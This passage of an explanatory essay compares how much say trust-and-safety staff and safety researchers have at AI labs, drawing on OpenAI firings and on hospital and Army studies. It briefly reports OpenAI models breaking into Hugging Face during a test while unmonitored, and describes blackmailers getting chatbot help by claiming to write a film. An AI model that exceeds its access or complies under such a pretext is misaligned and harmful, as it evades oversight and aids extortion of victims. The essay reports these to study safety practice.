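Neither side has published the evidence. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't establish whether the company fired the vice president for the alleged misconduct or for opposing the product. The case does show that a vice president in charge of usage rules could object to a feature without being able to stop the company from planning it.

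OpenAI postponed adult mode in March 2026, and the Financial Times reported later that month that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely. Beiermeister's objections may have contributed, but the outcome doesn't show that she had persuaded anyone. She had been gone for more than two months, other people had raised similar concerns, and OpenAI was also cutting back on side projects.

### Three firings in October 2026

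Some of OpenAI's safety researchers lost their jobs in a similar dispute. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on the company's investigation, and Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an outside research group that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. OpenAI fired both of them, along with Jasmine Wang, around the end of September, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

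News reports, including CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, often call all three researchers. But Wang was a program manager on the safety team, so even this case isn't only about research staff.

OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust their work required. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the firings with METR or the Hugging Face incident. On October 9, in a post quoted by CBS News, it said a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies.

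The three had published a four-page letter the day before, denying that they had leaked concerns about Astra to The Information, a technology news site, or done anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They urged OpenAI to keep its models easy to monitor and to honor its commitment to let outside auditors work inside the company. They also warned that such abrupt firings would make other employees afraid to speak.

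Their individual accounts differ. Korbak said that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and he described that communication as his job. Wang said that OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports that the three believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, which the company denies.

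OpenAI hasn't disclosed the specific violations, so outsiders can't tell whose version is right. Talking to an auditor can be part of a person's job and still break a rule about what to share. But a company can easily use a vague rule about sensitive information to get rid of an inconvenient employee.

### Influence or publicity?

Korbak's research skills probably gave him unusual influence. He dealt directly with the outsiders who were investigating his employer, a job few T&S analysts are likely to get. OpenAI also took the technical problem seriously, and by August it had required closer monitoring of its most capable training runs, after admitting that it hadn't been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated the model's abilities, according to Constantin's report on the new rules.

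Once OpenAI's leaders lost trust in the researchers, none of this gave them any more protection than Beiermeister had. Korbak said a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

Their letter did get a great deal of publicity, and Fortune, CBS News and NPR all covered it within about a day. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team the same month, also got coverage when he used his departure to call for safeguards like those in the nuclear industry. But the firing of Beiermeister, who came from the policy side, made the news too. Seniority, a conflict with a famous company and a subject like erotica may attract reporters as much as a research career does.

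The policy executive got a better result than the researchers, since OpenAI shelved the product she opposed, but the cases are too different to compare fairly. Adult mode was one optional feature of ChatGPT, while the researchers were concerned with how OpenAI supervises its most important models. A company can give up a side project far more easily than it can let outsiders inspect its central work. To find out whether researchers have more influence, we would need cases in which they and T&S staff objected to similar products and the company had as much to lose by agreeing, and no public cases come close to that.

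Publicity can also lead to influence if a regulator, a board member or a large customer reads about a problem and asks questions. This takes time, and the person who raised the concern may have left the company by then.

### What trust-and-safety staff report

*Advancing Trust & Safety* (Evans, 2025), the 5Rights Foundation's study of the profession, is mostly about social media and other online platforms. It draws on testimony from current and former T&S staff, including whistleblowers, academic research, and guidance from professional bodies. Evans, who used to work at TikTok, concludes that these staff have no clear mandate and have to argue for safety repeatedly, and that executives can overrule them.

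The study cites research commissioned by the British government, which found that product teams consulted T&S teams during the design phase only 52 percent of the time. They more often consulted them once the product was built and ready to launch, which the T&S staff considered too late. By then, preventing the photo editor from undressing people might mean rebuilding it, whereas a few months earlier it might have meant changing one line of a plan.

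In the same research, half of the respondents from large platforms said product development was the hardest stage of a product's life for them, and half said governance. An even split with nobody choosing the other three options suggests that very few people answered, so the result deserves little weight. The staff also reported needing approval from senior directors, vice presidents or top executives for many decisions.

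Meta is Evans' clearest example of a company bypassing its experts. Before it relaxed its rules on hate speech in January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg consulted a small group that included public policy and communications staff. The New York Times described a six-week sprint that surprised even employees on the company's policy and integrity teams. Meta normally took months over such changes and invited employees and outside groups to comment. This time, many of the people who would have to apply the new rules were neither consulted nor informed.

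*Trust and Safety*, a paper from the Institute for Information Law (IViR) in Amsterdam, similarly concludes from interviews with T&S professionals that they lack the visibility, resources and authority to do their jobs meaningfully, and that many companies are giving the work a lower priority. According to the paper, to represent the public interest inside a company, such staff would have to take part in product design and business decisions, which they rarely do now.

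Both studies rely on T&S staff's own view of their power. People in most departments can probably remember being overruled, and a product manager might complain that T&S staff delayed a launch for no good reason. Neither study compares T&S staff with safety researchers.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* comes closer to a comparison, because many of its interviewees had technical jobs. It draws on interviews conducted between February and July 2023 with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. At least nine were engineers and four were researchers. The study left out people who only did research and had no contact with products.

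These people also had little authority. One recalled that their team had product managers, engineers and designers but no product, so it had to search the company for teams willing to work with it. The willing teams often had a member with a personal interest in ethics and some spare time. An applied scientist said that each collaboration began at a different stage and came with different access to information. Some interviewees ran workshops or made friends to find out what other teams were planning.

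The ethics staff succeeded most when they presented a problem as a legal compliance or product quality issue. A biased speech recognition system, for example, is easy to describe as a product that works badly for some customers. This strategy fails for harms that break no law and don't bother the customer. A customer who gets a chatbot's help with blackmail, for instance, has no reason to complain about the product's quality.

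This suggests that technical skill alone doesn't give people much say over products. The interviewees lacked ownership, since the product teams could decline to work with them. The interviews took place at social media and business software companies, and the ethics teams were new, so safety researchers at an AI lab may have more say, especially as they often help train the model. Still, Evans quotes William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on alignment research, describing a pattern of pressure to ship products at the expense of safety processes.

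### Would a veto help?

Evans wants companies to let T&S staff change, delay or stop a product if nobody has dealt adequately with its risks. She points to finance, where regulators encourage a "culture of challenge" between traders and the people who check their risks. Equal status is part of this, because checkers with lower pay, grades and job titles than the traders may find it harder to say no. She recommends that T&S staff have different but equivalent pay, partly to protect their independence.

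Vaishnavi J, who has worked at Meta, Google and Twitter, would like product teams to treat safety the way they now treat privacy. She told Evans that since the European Union's privacy law took effect, teams have to think about privacy at every stage and routinely include specialists in the sign-off.

A signature may not mean much, however. *Minimum Viable Ethics* cites Waldman's argument that technology companies limit privacy specialists' contact with product teams and settle for paperwork. A T&S manager who sees a product two days before launch, with no time to test it, can't judge the risk even if they sign the form.

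A veto would also have drawbacks. Someone who gets the blame for every scandal, but no credit for a successful product, has a reason to delay too much. Some delays would harm users, for instance by holding back a better tool for detecting fraud. OpenAI's ban on filibusters prevents this problem by leaving the final decision to the chief executive. One compromise would let T&S staff delay a launch for, say, ten days, during which an executive could overrule them only in writing. Staff would gain time and a record of their advice, and the company could still launch.

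### Why trust-and-safety staff stay quiet

Trust-and-safety staff who can't stop a launch from inside the company rarely try to stop it by talking to the press. After the TrustCon conference in July 2025, the journalist Casey Newton complained in his newsletter Platformer that, as far as he could tell, no leader in the field had publicly resigned in protest at companies' retreat from their rules on hate speech and misinformation. Dozens of readers wrote to him to explain why.

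Many T&S staff feared losing their jobs, and some worried even more that nobody else would hire them. The industry was shrinking, and the largest platforms had moved in the same political direction, so a critic of one might not be welcome at the others. AI labs may have given T&S staff more places to work since then, but a reputation for talking to reporters could hurt their chances there too.

Others feared for their safety. Several mentioned the harassment of Yoel Roth, who had led trust and safety at Twitter. One reader described websites that publish critics' personal details, which government agencies then use to target those critics. Safety researchers can also face hostility, but they rarely have to tell large numbers of angry people that they have broken a rule.

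Some readers thought speaking out would achieve nothing, and a few objected to the idea itself. Chris Roberts, a T&S leader who shared Newton's disappointment about the cuts, told Platformer that the work "can only be successful" behind the scenes. On this view, an analyst who embarrasses her company may win one argument but lose the trust she needs to win later ones. Another reader described ordinary staff as cogs and thought Newton should blame the executives.

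These opinions, mostly about social media, come from people who chose to write to a newsletter, and nobody has asked safety researchers the same questions. The three people OpenAI fired also reported that their former colleagues were afraid to speak, so fear isn't unique to trust-and-safety staff. But a researcher who loses her job over a public complaint is more likely than they are to have other offers, and she may gain admirers in a field where warning about danger is part of the work.

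If T&S staff do keep quiet more often, the public record will contain too few of their objections. Outsiders could conclude that researchers raise most of the concerns at AI labs, when they may only be hearing from the people who risk the least by talking. Evans recommends that companies keep written records of T&S advice, including advice that executives reject. A lab that kept such records for both groups could compare how often, and how early, it acted on each group's warnings. It would have to account for how serious each risk was and how much the fix would cost, because a group that asks only for small changes will have its requests accepted more often.

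## Do status gaps make the two groups less willing to work together?

Nobody appears to have tested this at an AI lab. In hospitals, nurses and therapists feel less safe raising problems than doctors do, although the size of the difference depends partly on how the doctors in charge behave. A status gap at a lab could have a similar effect. Privacy rules, deadlines and separate managers also keep safety researchers and trust-and-safety (T&S) staff apart, and would do so even if the groups fully respected each other.

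### What each group needs from the other

Anthropic expects its alignment researchers to write scripts and prompts that produce evaluation questions efficiently. Scripts can help a safety researcher produce many sextortion requests, but they don't make the requests resemble what blackmailers actually type, because most will still be ones a researcher would think of.

At Anthropic, the exploitation analyst collects real examples of violations and maintains "golden" datasets of cases whose labels other people can trust. She also makes the hard judgments, such as where permitted adult content ends and exploitation begins. A researcher who gets those labels wrong may train the model to follow the wrong rule.

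In return, analysts need better filters and models from researchers. An analyst who can only ban accounts will keep seeing the same excuse from new accounts until the model stops complying with requests that use it.

Anthropic's job advertisements suggest that the two groups mostly deal with each other through intermediaries, so a researcher may often hear about an analyst's findings second-hand. The analyst works with product, engineering and data science staff, and reports gaps in the rules to policy staff. The alignment researcher often works with the teams for interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), fine-tuning and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Neither advertisement mentions the other job. However, the researcher's list isn't meant to be complete, and Anthropic does expect its Safeguards engineers to pass patterns of abuse to research teams.

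### From the queue to a changed model

Suppose an analyst notices that a dozen blackmailers told the chatbot they were writing a short film. Several people have to act before the model changes, and the finding can get lost at any point.

| Step | How a status gap could stop it | What else could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst writes up the pattern | She expects nobody to read it, so she bans the accounts and moves on | Her queue is too long |
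| An engineer adjusts the filter | He puts analysts' requests last | The new filter would block real screenwriters |
| A researcher takes up the problem | She considers it routine moderation | She isn't allowed to read the conversations |
| The researcher builds a test | She labels the cases without consulting the analyst | The analyst is on call that week |
| The training team changes the model | It trusts the researcher's other projects more | The change makes the model worse at fiction |
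| The analyst checks whether the abuse has fallen | Nobody tells her that the model changed | The blackmailers have switched to song lyrics |

A status gap can therefore make the analyst say less or make her colleagues listen less. Both happen in medicine. *Making it safe* (Nembhard and Edmondson, 2006) cites an analysis of malpractice cases in which doctors ignored important information from nurses and nurses withheld information that doctors needed. It cites another study in which nurses found creative ways around problems but generally didn't tell anyone higher up. An analyst who quietly bans the dozen accounts is doing much the same thing, because she has dealt with her cases but left the weakness in the model.

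Software can take over some of the work of spotting problems. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe an Anthropic system that summarizes conversations, groups similar ones and shows the groups to staff. They compared what the company's filters flagged with a Claude model's ratings of how worrying each conversation was. In one group of "unconstrained" role-plays on sensitive themes, the filters flagged only 31 percent of the conversations. The filters also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged innocent people who wanted help with their résumés or with Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

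If the film-script excuse became common, Clio might reveal it without an analyst having to persuade anyone. But Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so it isn't useful for a single extreme case, and it can't determine what a user intends. Someone still has to notice the first blackmailer who uses the excuse and convince a colleague that the case matters.

### Speaking up in intensive care

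The best-known evidence on status and speaking up comes from neonatal intensive care units (NICUs). Nembhard and Edmondson invited 40 American and Canadian units to join a survey between July 2003 and May 2004. Twenty-three agreed, and 1,440 of their staff replied. The survey measured psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without being punished or humiliated. Staff rated statements such as "Members of this NICU are able to bring up problems and tough issues" from 1 to 7.

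Doctors felt safest, followed by nurses and then respiratory therapists. The correlation between being a doctor and feeling safe was only 0.14, but because only about one respondent in twelve was a doctor, that corresponds to a gap of roughly half a point on the seven-point scale between doctors and the other respondents. This gap is noticeable, but small enough that many nurses must have felt safer than many doctors.

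The gap also varied between units. Nembhard and Edmondson asked nurses and therapists whether the doctors in charge invited and valued other people's opinions. They didn't use the doctors' answers, since people may overestimate how welcoming they are. Where nurses and therapists rated the doctors as more inclusive, they felt nearly as safe as the doctors did. Staff in units with more psychological safety were also keener on projects to improve care.

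It is less clear that inclusive doctors caused any of this. Nembhard and Edmondson surveyed each unit once, and a nurse who is happy at work might give high ratings both to how safe she feels and to her bosses. More than half of the staff didn't reply. If those who felt least safe were the least likely to answer, the survey understates the problem. It also measured enthusiasm for improving care, not whether nurses reported more problems or whether more babies recovered.

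*Psychological Safety in Intensive Care Unit Rounding Teams* (2021) later studied the same subject with daily surveys in 12 intensive care units over two weeks. In its account of that study, Carnegie Mellon University also describes the role of inclusive leaders as key.

AI labs differ from these hospitals in at least two ways. A doctor directs the nurse's work, while a safety researcher usually isn't the analyst's boss. The analyst therefore risks less by annoying the researcher, but the researcher also has less obligation to reply. The second difference is that everyone in an intensive care unit can see the same baby, while an analyst and a researcher may never look at the same case, so they have fewer occasions to talk. The hospital findings make it plausible that a lab analyst keeps quiet because of her status, but we can't assume the half-point difference applies to labs.

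### Status or misunderstanding?

People can fail to share knowledge for reasons that have little to do with rank. *Sharing Meaning Across Occupational Communities*, a study of engineers, technicians and assemblers on a production floor, traced their misunderstandings to differences in their language, where they worked and how they thought of the product. They overcame these problems when someone offered a solution that made sense in the other group's terms.

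A researcher and an analyst could easily misunderstand each other about false positives, the harmless conversations that a filter flags. The researcher would see a 2 percent false-positive rate as something to balance against the rate of missed abuse, while the analyst might think of 400 screenwriters appealing their bans. Raising the analyst's pay wouldn't fix this, but it would probably help if the two spent an afternoon reviewing the same twenty conversations and arguing about which ones break the rules.

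Two groups can work together well despite a status gap. For *Beyond Occupational Differences* (2014), DiBenigno and Kellogg observed nurses and patient care technicians in two units of an American hospital for 12 months. Both units had the same gap in status and expertise, the same kinds of patients and the same management, but the two groups worked together well in only one of them. The researchers attributed this to the fact that age, race and other personal characteristics didn't correlate with occupation in the successful unit. A nurse and a technician there could deal with each other as, say, two immigrants rather than as superior and subordinate.

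If that applies to labs, hiring patterns could affect cooperation. An analyst and a researcher who attended the same university or once worked at the same company might talk easily despite the difference in their pay. A lab that recruits all its researchers from a few PhD programs and all its analysts from social media companies would have fewer such connections between the two groups. These studies are good evidence that misunderstanding and personal ties can affect cooperation, but because each covered only one workplace in depth, they are not good evidence of how often those factors matter more than status.

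### What research partnerships can and can't tell us

Unlike most lab projects, academic papers leave a public record of who worked together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among people with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of co-authorship ties joined people in the same category, such as safety or ethics. Chains of up to five co-authorships linked 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5 percent expected if the category labels had been assigned at random.

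Other numbers in the study make the divide look less severe. Of these repeat authors, 51 percent had a mixed record, though one paper with keywords from both fields was enough to qualify. The best-connected 1 percent of authors sat on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure was still 52.9 percent when the field labels were shuffled. Most of this dependence on a few people therefore exists because they write many papers with many colleagues, whatever their field.

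Academics are still only a weak proxy for the staff of one company. Two academics who never write a paper together may just be interested in different questions, while an analyst and a researcher at the same lab have an employer who can tell them to cooperate. The study also doesn't measure status, so it can't show whether people in either field look down on those in the other.

Menking, Elswah and colleagues (2025) write directly about T&S in *Bridging Boundaries*, but they cover partnerships between organizations rather than departments. The seven work at universities, nonprofits, an outsourcing company and the Danish competition authority. They observe that T&S researchers from different backgrounds often don't work together, so academics have less access to companies' data and company researchers lack theory.

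Menking and colleagues' explanation is mostly about incentives. Universities reward publications, and a study may take years, while companies reward research that improves a product and often want results within weeks or months. Companies also discourage staff from publishing unfavorable findings, and managers may disregard research that doesn't fit their priorities. Menking and colleagues draw on their own experience of partnerships between universities and companies and didn't measure how often these problems occur.

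Inside a lab, nondisclosure agreements are much less of an obstacle because both groups work for the company that owns the data, but the difference in rewards could remain. Anthropic's alignment researchers contribute to papers and talks, while the exploitation analyst writes intelligence reports for colleagues. If the analyst spent a week preparing cases for a research project, the researcher might get a publication while the analyst's own queue grew.

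### Whose name goes on joint work?

The Clio paper combines research with enforcement, but its byline doesn't show whether the two groups shared credit. It lists all 21 authors under Anthropic without their teams, so it is unclear how many, if any, were operations staff.

The paper's description of the enforcement work doesn't name the people who did it. When Clio turned up a suspicious group of conversations, "designated members of our Trust and Safety team" reviewed it. Their investigations led Anthropic to remove accounts that were producing search-engine spam, generating explicit content or reselling access to Claude. The team also reviewed groups of conversations about the 2024 American elections. The bans that resulted from this work are some of the paper's main evidence that Clio is useful for safety.

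Some of those reviewers may be among the 21 authors, and others may prefer to stay anonymous because T&S staff sometimes face threats and work under aliases. Leaving a reviewer unnamed is therefore not necessarily a slight, though the paper won't help her much when she looks for another job.

The question of credit also applies to system cards, the documents in which labs describe a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic's alignment researchers do assessments that appear in them, and its enforcement analyst for safety evaluations also tests models before launch. Misuse reports depend on investigators' cases. A short statement of which teams did what would show whether a lab credits both groups, and wouldn't expose anyone who wanted to stay anonymous.

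### Privacy, deadlines and separate managers

A researcher who never asks to see an analyst's cases may seem aloof when she is only following access rules. According to Tamkin and colleagues, when Anthropic uses Clio to investigate abuse, it lets only a few authorized staff see the results, because they can be traced to individual accounts. Clio's ordinary analyses are safer to share, but they leave out private details and groups with too few accounts.

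If a researcher can't access the blackmailer's messages, someone has to turn them into an invented example. This takes time, depends on the analyst's judgment about which details mattered, and can remove the detail that made the excuse work. Privacy rules could therefore make researchers more dependent on analysts while making it harder for the two to work together.

Different deadlines can also discourage cooperation. A trust-and-safety analyst has to stop a blackmailer today, while a researcher's experiment might take three months. The analyst may see little point in helping to study an excuse that criminals will have abandoned by then. The researcher may reasonably prefer to study a general weakness rather than this week's version of it.

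Using different tools can also make it harder for the two groups to work together. The analyst finds cases by searching a database and writes notes that may be clear to another analyst, but the researcher needs hundreds of examples in a consistent format that her code can read. Unless someone has time to convert the cases, they are nearly useless to her, even if she respects the analyst who found them.

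Separate managers make this worse if each rewards only work for their own team. Bechky and Chung, who compared equipment manufacturing with film sets, argue that coordination depends partly on how much occupations rely on one another and on whether the organization acknowledges them. If analysts and researchers at a lab have to finish a project together, both managers have a reason to care about it.

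A lab could separate status from some of these other causes with a simple trial. It would send researchers analysts' reports about new kinds of abuse, half of them, chosen at random, under the analyst's name and the rest, with the text unchanged, under the name of a Safeguards engineer who had agreed to take part. Privacy rules, deadlines and formatting would be the same for both halves. If researchers followed up on 60 percent of the engineers' reports and 30 percent of the analysts', the sender's standing would be the likely reason. The trial would miss reports that analysts never bothered to write.

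### What might help?

A study of the US Army provides the most striking evidence for a remedy. Commanders wanted soldiers ready to fight, while mental health staff wanted them to recover. In *Warriors versus experts*, DiBenigno (2016) studied this conflict over 30 months and compared four combat brigades at one post, each with its own clinic.

All four clinics were close to the units they served. At two of them, the mental health staff had little personal contact with commanders, who followed their recommendations only 18 percent of the time. At the other two, each staff member worked with particular units but still worked alongside mental health colleagues. Commanders there followed 90 percent of recommendations, according to MIT Sloan's *Can organizational change help the Army address PTSD?* In a brigade served by one of the first two clinics, a soldier who needed round-the-clock watching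 had to sleep on a cot at his unit's front desk. Where staff and commanders knew each other, a soldier in the same position stayed at a sergeant's house.

The difference is very large, but it comes from four clinics, and nobody assigned the arrangements at random. Mental health staff who knew a commander well may also have learned to recommend only what he would accept, which would raise the percentage without helping soldiers. DiBenigno argues that working among their own colleagues protected the staff from adopting the commanders' point of view.

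A lab could copy this cheaply by giving each research team a regular contact, an analyst who would stay in Safeguards. The analyst would learn which cases the researchers could use, and the researchers would learn whom to ask about a doubtful label. Moving the analyst into the research team permanently might help them cooperate more closely, but she could lose the colleagues who would support her when she disagreed with the researchers.

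Some evidence favors mixed teams. A report on a talk by Edmondson, *Psychological safety vital to patient care* (2017), describes hospital staff who worked together much more effectively once they had a team structure with shared accountability. Nembhard and Edmondson also cite a study of AIDS care in which nurses' relative status rose after hospitals created specialized units. The researchers thought this happened because people came to appreciate the nurses' specialist knowledge. Safety researchers on a team devoted to sextortion might similarly learn how much its analysts know. But the Army clinics suggest that sitting near each other isn't enough.

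There is less evidence for rotations, in which a researcher spends a few weeks on the review queue or an analyst joins a research project. A researcher who had handled fifty appeals would probably write better tests. Yet some hospitals rotate respiratory therapists in and out of neonatal intensive care, and therapists felt the least safe of the three groups. This may be because they have lower status, or because they are there only temporarily. A short rotation could teach people about each other's work without making the visitor comfortable enough to criticize it.

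Training leaders to ask for other people's opinions is easier to arrange. In another study that Nembhard and Edmondson cite, nurse and doctor leaders in two intensive care units spent 23.5 hours learning and practicing communication skills. Afterward, their staff thought leadership and communication between the professions had improved. This is better evidence that staff noticed a change than that they solved more problems. DiBenigno also found that one-off training days in the Army didn't have lasting effects. At a lab, a research lead could start by asking the analyst to speak first when the team reviews a new test, and later telling her what her comments changed.

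The evidence on shared credit comes mainly from practical experience. Menking and colleagues advise partners to agree on authorship in writing at the start, because unclear authorship often causes tension and is easy to prevent. An analyst who selected and labeled the cases could be an author, under an alias if she prefers. The lab would also have to count the work in her performance review, or her manager would still have good reason to question the time she spent on someone else's paper.
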